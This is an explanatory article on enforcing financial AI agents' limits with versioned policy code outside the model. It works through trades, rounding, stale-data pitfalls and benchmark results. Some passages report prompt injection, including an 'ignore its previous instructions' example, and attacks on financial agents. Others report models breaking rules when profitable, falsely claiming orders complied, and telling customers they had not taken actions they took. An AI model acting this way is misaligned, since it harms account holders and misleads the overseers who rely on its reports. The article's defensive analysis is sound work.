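# Versioned Policies and Policy Checks Outside the Model in Automated Financial Agents

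## How an automated financial agent works and what a policy is

An automated financial agent is a program in which a language model chooses financial actions, such as trades, payments or decisions about a customer's account, and carries them out through software tools. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull began offering AI trading agents to retail customers in 2026, and that all five put the risk of a bad investment decision on the customer.

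People who give an agent money usually want to limit how the agent uses it. A policy is a set of machine-checkable rules and parameter values that determine which actions the agent may take. Engineers can enforce a policy outside the language model by writing it as code, giving each version an identifier, and running the check where the model cannot alter it.

### One trade from start to finish

An example agent manages a $2,000,000 portfolio of digital tokens under "policy version 12". A policy version is one fixed, uniquely identified state of the policy, including every parameter and list it depends on. If the operator raises a single cap by one dollar, that creates version 13. In its first trade, the agent buys ether, the main token of the Ethereum network, for 20,000 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.

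Ordinary code around the model gathers the operator's instructions, the current balances, recent prices, perhaps some news, and a description of each available tool, and sends all of it to the model as text. The model outputs a proposal, a structured description of one action that is submitted for a decision before anything happens. The proposal for this trade has a few fields: buy ether, spend 20,000 USDC, accept no less than 7.9202 ether, and policy version 12.

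At this point no money has moved. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The developer's code reads them, runs the operation and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. AWS's *Tool use*, which documents Amazon's model-hosting service, describes much the same arrangement. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's own servers instead. But a tool that spends the firm's money is normally the firm's own code, so the firm can add a check between the model's request and the action.

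The policy engine sits in that gap. It is ordinary code that takes a proposal, trusted facts and a policy version and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or send to a person. The trusted facts are balances, prices and lists that the engine retrieves itself. If the proposal describes the portfolio as holding no ether, the engine ignores that and looks up the balance.

The verdict then goes to the enforcement point, the component every action must pass through to take effect. It holds the signing key or the exchange password and blocks whatever the policy engine has not allowed. This check protects very little if the agent has another route to the money, such as a web browser logged in to the exchange. Finally, the system stores a decision record (the proposal, the facts, the policy version, the verdict and the reasons) and returns the outcome to the model as text.

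### Three kinds of rule

A risk threshold is a numerical cap on exposure, order size, spending or loss. Version 12 has three: $50,000 per order, $200,000 per day, and 20% of the portfolio in any one asset ($400,000 here).

An eligibility rule is a yes-or-no condition on which parties or assets an agent may deal with. Version 12 contains a list of approved assets, which includes ether but not a token launched last night. A payments agent might have a rule that the recipient must be a verified customer.

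Slippage is the difference between the price quoted for a trade and the price obtained. It arises because markets move between quote and execution, and because a trade's own size moves the price against it (price impact). Version 12 requires the output to be at most 0.5% below the quote. It also requires the average price to be at most 1.5% above a reference price from a source independent of the quote, because the quote itself can be bad.

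Suppose the reference price is $2,500 per ether and an exchange quotes 7.96 ether for the 20,000 USDC. The minimum output under version 12 is 7.96 × 0.995 = 7.9202 ether, the figure in the proposal. At that output, the average price is 20,000 ÷ 7.9202, or about $2,525 per ether. Suppose also that the portfolio holds $300,000 of ether and the agent has spent nothing today.

| Rule in version 12 | Limit | First proposal |
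|---|---|---|
| Order size | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Spending per day | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of one asset | 20% of the portfolio | about 16% after the trade |
| Approved assets | must be on the list | ether is on the list |
| Output against quote | at most 0.5% below | 0.5% below at worst |
| Average price against reference price | at most 1.5% above | about 1.0% above at worst |

The proposal passes every rule, so the verdict is "allow". A proposal to spend $60,000 would fail the order-size rule regardless of its justification, because the $50,000 cap is a hard limit, which blocks the action. A soft limit only triggers a warning, which a person can override.

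### Where the approach comes from

The idea comes partly from electronic trading. Trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them, so brokers run automatic checks on size, price and credit before an order reaches the exchange, as the US Market Access Rule requires.

The other half comes from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with which user may open which file. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", a component that checks every access, that other programs cannot tamper with, and that is small enough to test thoroughly. Later standards separated the decision to allow an access from its enforcement. In XACML, a language for access rules from the standards body OASIS, a "policy decision point" makes the decision and a "policy enforcement point" carries it out. This lets an organisation change its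 rules without changing the code that enforces them.

The case for a policy check is stronger when a language model comes before it, because the model's output varies from run to run and the model can be redirected by text it reads.

### Why a model's output varies

A language model is a very large mathematical function that developers have fitted to huge amounts of text so that it predicts the next token. A token is a fragment of text that averages about 3.5 English characters in Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The "20,000" in a proposal is produced this way, from tokens that were likely given all the text before them.

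The software normally picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers, but in practice they often don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines report that they sent one request 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers, all short biographies of Richard Feynman, were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

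The answers differ because computers round as they add. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the text then differs from that point on. When the team rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on server load, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fastest such version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

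Customers of a commercial model rarely have that option, and some cannot even lower the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much of this variation reaches the actions by running six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as a reworded search or a date in another format. That is less reassuring for a trade, where the arguments are the asset, the amount and the recipient.

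*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested models on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 was given 50 faulty data records three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, ran 50 cases of a compliance task eight times each, and its decision and sequence of tools were the same every time for each case. Heavy variation is therefore not inevitable, but a consistent model may repeat the same mistake, and newer models may be better or worse in consistency or accuracy.

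### Text that carries instructions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV containing a hidden command for a screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A trading agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including news items, token descriptions and social media replies.

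Prompt injection works because the operator's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model as one stream of tokens. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no such separation.

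For this reason, NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats the attack as a residual risk that no product can fully remove, and tells designers to expect the worst that an attacker with direct access to the model's tools could do. Suppose the example agent's only tool buys tokens for the firm's own account. Under the policy, an attacker in complete control of the model could spend up to $200,000 a day, only on approved assets and at no more than 1.5% above the reference price. The firm would overpay by up to about $3,000 a day, not counting fees or any later fall in the market. Without the policy, it could lose the whole $2,000,000.

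### The same rule in the instructions and in code

The operator could put the order cap in the model's instructions, as "Never spend more than $50,000 on one order", or in the policy, as a line such as `deny if order_value_usd > 50000`. The two look equivalent, and a person would obey either.

In the instructions, the rule is a dozen or so tokens among many thousands. It makes an order above $50,000 less likely, but a long conversation, a conflicting goal or a planted command can make such an order more likely again, and models do break written rules in tests. Nobody can therefore tell from the written rule what will happen at $50,001. The line of code does show what will happen, and a tester can check it by trying $50,000 and $50,001. Because the code always gives the same verdict for the same inputs, it also allows replay, which means running the policy engine again on recorded inputs to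 see whether it gives the same verdict or what another version would give.

Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, that "probability is not a guarantee". Hua was arguing for escrow, collateral and insurance to repay users after an agent fails, but the reasoning applies just as well to a check before the money moves.

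Code can fail too, because it checks only what somebody thought to write down. Version 12 will approve a foolish purchase of ether if the price is fair, and a stale price or a mistyped cap will consistently produce the wrong verdict. So although instructions can't serve as the limit, they are still useful for judgements that nobody can reduce to a comparison and for steering the model away from proposals that the policy engine would refuse.

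### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On February 22, 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent its entire holding of a token instead. The widely reported value of about $250,000 comes from the agent's own post. The agent's creator, pashpashpash, gives the most direct account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* and values the loss at the higher figure in the title.

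The creator had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and an account on the social network X. Strangers then launched a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent developed a routine of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in replies to its posts. Then a session crashed because the name in one tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and the creator had to start a new session. The agent recovered the routine from the old transcripts, but not the fact that the wallet already held 52 million tokens.

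Soon afterwards a stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token, then checked its balance. It treated the whole balance as the amount it had just bought and sent all of it.

No attacker was involved; the creator at first suspected prompt injection but found none. According to Finder, the agent's instructions included the words "make no mistakes", a clear example of a rule that exists only as text. In a technical retrospective, the creator blames lost memory and mentions no limit on the size of a transfer.

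Policy version 12's $50,000 cap would have blocked the transfer if the tokens were valued at $450,000, or even $250,000. However, SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings* reports that the recipient sold them for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. If the policy engine had valued the tokens at what they would actually sell for, the transfer could have passed the cap. The list of approved assets would have blocked it at any valuation, since a days-old token launched by strangers should not be on that list.

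## How well models follow financial rules given in their instructions

Researchers measure how often models break financial rules by giving them written limits in simulated banks, markets and purchasing departments and counting the violations. A single accident, such as the Lobstar Wilde transfer, can't show that rate. In tests from 2026, models followed some simple rules almost perfectly, such as checking a customer's identity before doing anything else. They did much worse on rules that require a calculation, and when breaking a rule looked profitable, some models broke it even though they had understood it.

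These results support moving numerical limits into code. But some rules, such as recommending only suitable investments, are hard to write as a numerical comparison. For these, some designers have a second model judge what the first one proposes, though the second model also makes mistakes.

### Valid orders and fee arithmetic

Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 how to invest small sums and checked whether each answer was an order worth sending to a broker. They scored the answers on validity rather than profit, because short-run returns are mostly noise. An answer was valid if it met every constraint on a fixed list. For example, it could not spend more than the available cash, name a security outside the allowed list or incur an avoidable fee.

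The broker in the experiment charges $2.50 for each $1,000 tranche that an order starts. The fee on an order of *a* dollars is therefore:

fee(*a*) = ⌈*a* ÷ 1,000⌉ × $2.50

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". One order for $900 starts one tranche and costs $2.50. Two orders for $450 start one tranche each and cost $5.00 in total, so the checking code rejects the split. Splitting $1,900 into two orders for $950 is fine, because the fee is $5.00 either way. If fees may take at most 1% of an order, the smallest permitted order is $2.50 ÷ 0.01 = $250.

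Both models handled the $900 case correctly in an easy pilot. Barbieri and colleagues then wrote 24 harder scenarios, with cash amounts on either side of the tranche boundaries. They ran each scenario three times under each of three prompts, for a total of 72 runs per model and prompt. The table shows the share of runs that produced valid orders.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.60 | 0.53 |
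| Task and rules in prose | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Task and arithmetic already done by code | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The facts supplied with each scenario never stated the fee, so the first row is a harsh test of rule-following. The second row is more informative. With the rules written out, GPT-5.5 had one fewer valid run and Opus 4.8 had three more.

With the task-only prompt, GPT-5.5 produced 29 splits that raised the fee and 18 orders below the $250 minimum. Opus 4.8 gave no amounts in 30 runs, which counts as invalid but would not have cost anyone money. When code supplied the arithmetic, the only error in 144 runs was that Opus 4.8 recommended a security the portfolio already held, in a scenario that did not allow this.

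Neither model had tools, so a model with a calculator might have done better. But a firm that runs code to do the arithmetic can use the same code to check the order.

Comparing an agent's choices with an expert's would not reveal such errors. In a separate set of 120 scenarios, Barbieri and colleagues ran five artificial advisers with known behaviour. One chose almost the same securities as the reference portfolio (an agreement score of 0.94 out of 1), but it split its orders badly and was valid in only 58% of runs.

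### Results from newer models

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as traders in a simulated stock market in late September and early October 2026. A model started each session with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The prompt stated the market's rules. In one version, these included a daily price band, which bars trades more than a set percentage away from the previous day's close, and a ban on selling shares bought the same day. Code checked every order before executing it.

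On average, the code rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.9% from Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra placed no orders in about 42% of its sessions, and counting each of those as zero rejections lowered its average. The averages may overstate rejections in ordinary use, because two thirds of the sessions included instructions either to pursue nothing but profit or to avoid detection, which a sensible operator would not give. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% when the prompt called it aggressive and 3.2% when it was called conservative.

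The prompts also left out a few facts that the code used, such as how many shares the trader had bought that day. Adding those facts made little difference. The rates were then 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Arithmetic errors did not cause all of the rejected orders. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then submitted an order to sell 900 shares at $118.10, above the maximum permitted price of $112.53, and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

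Calculation was the main problem in retail banking. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) gave four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a 1,746-word bank manual and ran 3,120 simulated customer conversations. The models handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the software around them. They got every identity check right. But customers had 14 days to withdraw from a loan, and when the models had to count those days from calendar dates, they handled only 67% to 71% of cases correctly, whichever software was used. Huyut had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so stronger settings might narrow the gap.

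In 26% of the violations, the model told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. In a typical case, the model cancelled a loan after the deadline, then said it could not cancel because the deadline had passed. Someone auditing only the conversation would record this as a correct refusal.

### Pressure and attack

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether models follow a rule when doing so costs more money. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agent, and their instructions included a regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt simply stated the requirement, ten of the twelve complied every time.

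Compliance fell when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. The fine equals the money saved by breaking the rule, so when an audit is unlikely, breaking it costs less on average. Across all conditions, which included pressure from managers and colleagues, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its explanation. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight. The strongest commercial models were not tested, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

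*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it uses deliberate attacks. It simulates 31 financial workflows with 107 known weaknesses, such as a way to get a loan approved fraudulently, and tries eight attack techniques on each weakness, for a total of 856 attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

A real attacker can try more than one technique, so the second figure is less reassuring than it looks. At least one of the eight techniques worked on 26% of the weaknesses with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 86% with Qwen3-Max. *FinVault* appeared in January 2026 and covers older models, so its rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

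### Following a procedure

An agent can reach the right result and still break the rules. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored result and procedure separately on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields. Seven models reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but reached it and followed the required procedure in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. For example, an agent might correctly file a payment dispute but never tell the customer that the bank needs the complaint in writing.

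The 13.8% figure depends heavily on a language model's judgement. Code checked the order of steps and the agent's permissions, while a language model judged the wording. Of the 466 runs with a right result and a wrong procedure, only the model judge marked 329 as failures. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88.3% of 120 runs, but the team had used those same runs to refine it.

Policies can also be ambiguous, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that graders may count the ambiguity as the agent's error. In *NOMOS*, for example, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent with an airline's written policy in its instructions. They found violations in 66.3% of the calls that changed something, such as a booking, but in 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation. Whoever puts a rule into code has to choose between such readings before the agent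 starts work.

### A language model as the check

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied whether a second model could catch rule-breaking by other models in a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. Ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, traded, exchanged messages and launched their own tokens. Their prompts gave them roles such as promoter, large investor and retail trader, and told some of them to manipulate the market. The team ran the exchange eight times for 72 rounds each, using two price histories, with the second model's check on in four runs and off in the other four.

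The check was a language model that read each financial request and returned Allow, Flag or Block. Only Block stopped a request. Across the four runs with the check on, it reviewed 5,435 requests and labelled 2,878 as possible manipulation. It blocked 503 of those, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266, so about 83% of them could go ahead.

The judge blocked some types of suspected manipulation more often than others. It blocked 45.8% of suspected pump-and-dump requests, in which organisers promote an asset and then sell it to the people they have attracted. It blocked 11.2% of requests involving suspected coordination between agents, and none of the 41 suspected cases of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The same judge both labelled the requests and decided whether to block them, so these figures do not show how many requests were really manipulative.

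One series of events shows what such a check can miss. An agent named GoldenWhale launched a token called MOON, kept about 35 million of them and privately asked an agent named CryptoGuru to promote it. CryptoGuru publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times, and a retail agent bought 1.8 million tokens. The judge blocked the organisers' first attempts to sell, and much later blocked four more attempts by GoldenWhale in consecutive rounds. In the next round it flagged GoldenWhale's request but did not block it. By the end of that round GoldenWhale had no MOON left and about $17,000 more in cash. The logs do not show that this request led to the sale, but that is the most likely explanation.

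The judge received GoldenWhale's request and some of its earlier actions and messages, but not the other agents' messages, so it could not connect CryptoGuru's promises with GoldenWhale's holdings. No rule carried a block forward to the next attempt, so an agent could repeat a blocked request until it got a different answer.

Code that checks one request at a time would miss the same problems. Under policy version 12, four orders for $50,000 each are within the order cap, and the engine stops a fifth on the same day only because it keeps a running total. The list of approved assets would block MOON, but it would not stop several agents from working together to manipulate an approved token.

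### Rules that resist exact statement

The reason to use a model as a judge is that nobody has stated some rules exactly. A suitability rule requires an investment to fit the customer's finances, aims and tolerance for loss. Rules against money laundering require a bank to notice when the purpose of a payment is suspicious. Code can compare a customer's age or income with a threshold, but two customers with identical figures may need different advice because of something they said.

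*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests whether agents can recognise fraud when the request itself looks ordinary. In one kind of case, a caller asks to move money between two accounts in the same name, which is normally harmless. If the caller has already admitted that the money is another company's payroll, the agent should refuse. The transfer request is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires understanding the conversation. In a preliminary trial with one attempt per task, four agents handled between 49% and 65% of 107 fraud attempts safely.

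A separate reviewer can help an agent follow its rules. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had a second model read the whole conversation and tell the agent how to correct a non-compliant action. With the reviewer, the share of airline-service tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer also caught more violations than checks on the values in each request, while blocking fewer actions. Airline bookings differ from investments, but a bank's rules on consent and disclosure depend on the conversation in much the same way.

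In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi used a model to turn written policies into fixed checks that ran without a model. The share of calls that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in shop tests. In a simulated bank, the success rate of prompt injection attacks fell from 46.5% to zero.

The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary banking tasks with the checks and 79.2% without them. With only 16 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or paid before. When a customer asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the check refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. The same rule stopped attackers who had planted their own account numbers in such files.

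### How reliable model judges are

Luo and colleagues also had four models judge 256 orders, half of them invalid, that their code had already decided. Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly accepted 6.25% of the invalid orders, and 14.84% when it also saw the trader's explanation. When its prompt told it to check the order against each relevant limit and balance, it wrongly accepted 1.56% (2 of 128) and never rejected a valid order. The other three judges showed no clear change. A designer who uses a model judge should therefore be wary of showing it the agent's justification. A judge is unnecessary for limits like these, since code had supplied the correct answers.

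Recognising market manipulation is closer to the tasks for which people want judgement. Luo and colleagues marked 900 trades in simulated records and asked whether each was part of a manipulation. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. Four language models scored between 60.6% and 70.9%, and a set of handwritten thresholds scored 70.0%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89.2% after training on 900 labelled examples. The comparison was uneven because the language models had received no examples, but a firm with its own labelled cases may do better with a small trained detector than with a general-purpose model.

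A judge can also share the agent's weaknesses. In the bank simulation, Huyut had a second copy of the same model review every action, which cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases. The review made no difference on the 14-day withdrawal rule, probably because both copies miscounted the days.

Models can also be manipulated into breaking the rules, and this seems to work best where the rules leave room for discretion. In *FinVault*, nine of the ten models were easier to attack in insurance, where staff often weigh exceptions and urgent claims, than in lending, where more decisions follow numerical thresholds. Specialised safety models did not reliably distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. Llama Guard 4 detected the most attacks, at 61.1%, but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents another model-based reviewer, calls it "a probabilistic aid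 for policy adherence, not a guarantee" and advises against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions.

### Letting the model investigate and code decide

A hybrid system gives each part the work it does best. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a hybrid for small investors in which a trained portfolio model proposes trades and a language model reviews them. The language model chooses which stocks to investigate and can look up news, earnings announcement dates and recent prices.

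Under fixed thresholds, the system suppresses the trade if the company announces earnings within two trading days or its share price has moved by 10% or more in ten days. A move between 6% and 10% only adds a warning. Code recalculates the price category from the data the reviewer retrieved and overrides the reviewer's category if it differs.

The reviewer can change a purchase or sale to "hold" or attach a warning, but it cannot propose a trade, reverse one or relax a limit. Separate code caps each order at $5,000 by default, and the customer must confirm every trade.

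The design still depends on the reviewer more than it needs to. If the reviewer fails, proposals go to the customer as if it had found nothing wrong. Pishehvar calls this fail-safe because a failure cannot create new trades, but a failure can also let through a trade that the thresholds should have stopped. In the example on the system's dashboard, the news and earnings tools had returned errors, so the reviewer had only price movements to assess. The reviewer may also never look up a stock's price, and then the code has no figure to check. It would be safer for code to fetch prices and earnings dates for every proposal, hold the trade if the data are missing, and leave only the open-ended reading to the model.

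Pishehvar had not yet opened the system to customers, so nobody knows how many bad trades the reviewer would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

The example agent could use a similar arrangement. The 20,000 USDC purchase of ether passes every rule in version 12, but a reviewer might find reports of a serious flaw in Ethereum's software and send the trade to a person. A mistaken or manipulated reviewer could delay good trades and miss bad ones, but it could not raise a cap or add a token to the approved list.

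## Writing risk thresholds and eligibility rules as code

A risk manual might include the rule "avoid large positions in a single asset". A program can't check this rule until someone decides how large is too large, whether to measure the position before or after the trade, which prices to use and what to do when a price is missing. Version 12 sets the maximum at 20% of the portfolio, but the other decisions can also change the result of the check.

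Many builders of trading agents have not written their risk limits as code. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 agents that trade options, contracts on which the seller can lose far more than the buyer paid. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before the trade, and only 4 calculate an order's maximum loss and cap it.

Some evidence suggests that limits in code hold when written guidance fails. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a live test in which six leading models each traded $10,000 for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. The models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. The only risk controls that held were a 15% cap on any one market and a check that the account could pay, both enforced in code. All six models still lost between 16% and 31%, since a cap on each market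 does not stop a long run of bad bets.

### The concentration rule

The concentration rule compares the position after the trade with the whole portfolio. Let *H* be the value of the asset already in the portfolio, *a* the amount the order would spend and *V* the value of the portfolio. A purchase passes if:

(*H* + *a*) ÷ *V* ≤ 20%

Suppose the portfolio holds $370,000 of ether. An order for $20,000 brings the position to $390,000, which is 19.5% of $2,000,000, so the engine allows it. A second identical order would bring the position to $410,000, or 20.5%, so the engine rejects it. *V* stays at $2,000,000 in both calculations because the agent is swapping one asset for another.

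Both calculations count the order at the $20,000 spent. The ether received may be worth slightly less. At the reference price of $2,500, the minimum output of 7.9202 ether is worth $19,800.50. Counting the full amount spent is simpler, and any error makes the rule slightly stricter.

The second order fails only if the engine has counted the first. An exchange may take a while to update its balances, and until then the portfolio still appears to hold $370,000 of ether. *H* must therefore include orders that the engine has approved but the exchange has not yet settled.

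*V* should include only approved assets. Otherwise a stranger could raise the cap by sending the agent worthless tokens. A gift like the one Lobstar Wilde received, counted at $450,000, would raise the cap on ether from $400,000 to $490,000.

The rule should also apply only to purchases. If the price of ether rises until the position reaches 22%, a $20,000 sale would still leave it at about 21%. A rule that tested every order would block the sale and keep the agent in a position that is too large.

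Rounding can reverse a verdict too. If a programmer rounds the share to a whole percentage in Python, 20.5 becomes 20, because Python rounds ties to the nearest even number. The second order would then pass. Multiplying both sides avoids the division and the rounding:

```
if holding is None or portfolio is None:
    deny("position data missing")
elif 100 * (holding + spend) > 20 * portfolio:
    deny("more than 20% in one asset")
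```

Amounts should be whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, because ordinary arithmetic on decimal fractions is slightly inexact in most programming languages. The units must also match. The smallest unit is a millionth of a token for USDC and 10⁻¹⁸ of an ether for ether, so confusing the two makes an amount wrong by a factor of a trillion.

### Order size, spending and losses

The other thresholds need different facts. The daily loss limit in the last row is not in version 12, but an operator could add it in a new version.

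| Threshold | A purchase passes if | Where the engine gets the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | *a* ≤ $50,000 | amount from the proposal, valued at the engine's own price |
| Spending per day | *S* + *a* ≤ $200,000 | *S*, the spending approved in the past 24 hours, from the engine's own log |
| Share of one asset | (*H* + *a*) ÷ *V* ≤ 20% | balances from the exchange or blockchain, prices from an independent feed |
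| Daily loss | *V*₀ + *D* − *V* ≤ the loss limit | *V*₀, the value at the start of the day, and *D*, deposits minus withdrawals since then, from account records |

A cap on order size must cover both orders that state an amount of money and orders that state a quantity of an asset. OpenPit's *Policy contracts*, the documentation for a Python library of pre-trade checks, gives an example that handles both. If the order states an amount of money, the check compares it with the cap directly. If it states a quantity, the check first multiplies the quantity by the price in the order. The check rejects any order over the cap and returns a standard code, the amount requested and the maximum.

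The check can safely value a purchase at the order's limit price, because the purchase cannot cost more than that. For a sale, the limit is a minimum. An agent could offer 100 ether at a minimum of $1 each, and the check would value the order at $100 even though the ether is worth $250,000. The engine should therefore value sales and transfers at a price it has retrieved itself.

"Per day" also needs a definition. If the count restarts at midnight, an agent can spend $200,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $200,000 at 12:05 a.m. Version 12 avoids this by counting spending over the 24 hours before each order. The engine reserves the money when it approves an order and releases it if the exchange rejects the order. It must check the limit and reserve the money in a single step, or two simultaneous orders could use the same allowance.

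A loss limit needs the deposit term *D*, because new money can hide a loss. Suppose the portfolio starts the day at $2,000,000, the owner adds $50,000, and the value is now $1,980,000. The value has fallen by only $20,000, but the portfolio has lost $70,000, so a limit of 3%, or $60,000, should stop further purchases.

A daily limit can miss slow losses. An agent that loses 2.9% every day never reaches a 3% limit, yet it loses about a quarter of the portfolio in ten days. Wang and colleagues' own trading agent, Raven-Agent, measures the fall from the portfolio's highest value instead:

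drawdown = (*W*max − *W*) ÷ *W*max

*W* is the current value and *W*max is the highest value so far. When the drawdown passes a threshold, the agent may not open new positions. With a 10% threshold, the agent losing 2.9% a day would have to stop opening positions on the fourth day.

Raven-Agent also closes any position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost. A policy engine can't carry out this rule alone, because it only permits or refuses trades and doesn't start them. A firm that wants automatic sales needs a separate program to place the orders, which should go through the policy engine like any others.

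Some firms cap their estimated future losses. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, gives the example of a one-day "value at risk" of $1 million at 99% confidence, which means the firm expects to lose more than $1 million on only one day in a hundred. Code can check exactly whether the estimate exceeds the cap, but the estimate comes from a statistical model and may be badly wrong in an unusual market.

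### Missing and old data

If a fact is missing, the engine should refuse the purchase and must never substitute a default value. For example, if a request for the ether balance fails and the code treats the balance as zero, the second $20,000 order appears to bring the position to only 1% of the portfolio and passes.

OpenPit's example crashes when an order states a quantity but no price. The code that runs the check has to refuse the order whenever the check crashes, because otherwise the order would go through without being checked against the limit.

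Old data are harder to notice because they look normal. Each fact therefore needs a timestamp, and each rule needs a maximum age for the facts it uses. A balance from before the agent's last trade is out of date, while a price that is 60 seconds old may be recent enough for the concentration rule. The maximum ages belong in the policy because changing one can change a verdict.

When data are missing, a policy might refuse purchases but send sales to a person. Refusing a purchase usually does little harm because the agent can try again when the data return, whereas refusing a sale can lead to large losses if the market is falling.

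### Eligibility rules

An eligibility rule usually checks whether something is on a list. A list of permitted assets is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would let through a newly launched token that nobody had added yet. Raven-Agent uses a list of permitted contracts and rejects any contract that is not on it.

Code should compare unique identifiers rather than names, because different things can have the same name. Anyone can create a token and call it USDC. Investors also confuse shares with similar names. In March 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended trading in Zoom Technologies (ticker ZOOM), partly because investors were mistaking it for the video-call company (ticker ZM).

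| Rule | What the code compares | Who maintains the data | Verdict if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved asset | blockchain and contract address for a token, international security number for a share | operator | deny |
| Approved venue | the exchange's contract address or fixed connection address | operator | deny |
| Approved counterparty | account number or legal entity identifier | operator | deny |
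| Verified customer | customer number, verification status and expiry date | the firm's customer records | deny, or send to a person if the verification has expired |
| Sanctions | listed account, address or identity number, then name and date of birth | government | deny an exact match to an identifier, send a possible name match to a person |

The model can write "ether" in a proposal, but ordinary code should look up the asset's identifier in a fixed table. If the table has no entry for a name, or more than one, the engine refuses the proposal. A model asked to supply the identifier might copy a fake token's address from an attacker's web page. It might also get a character wrong, since an Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix and the model produces them a few at a time. A transfer to the wrong address is usually impossible to reverse.

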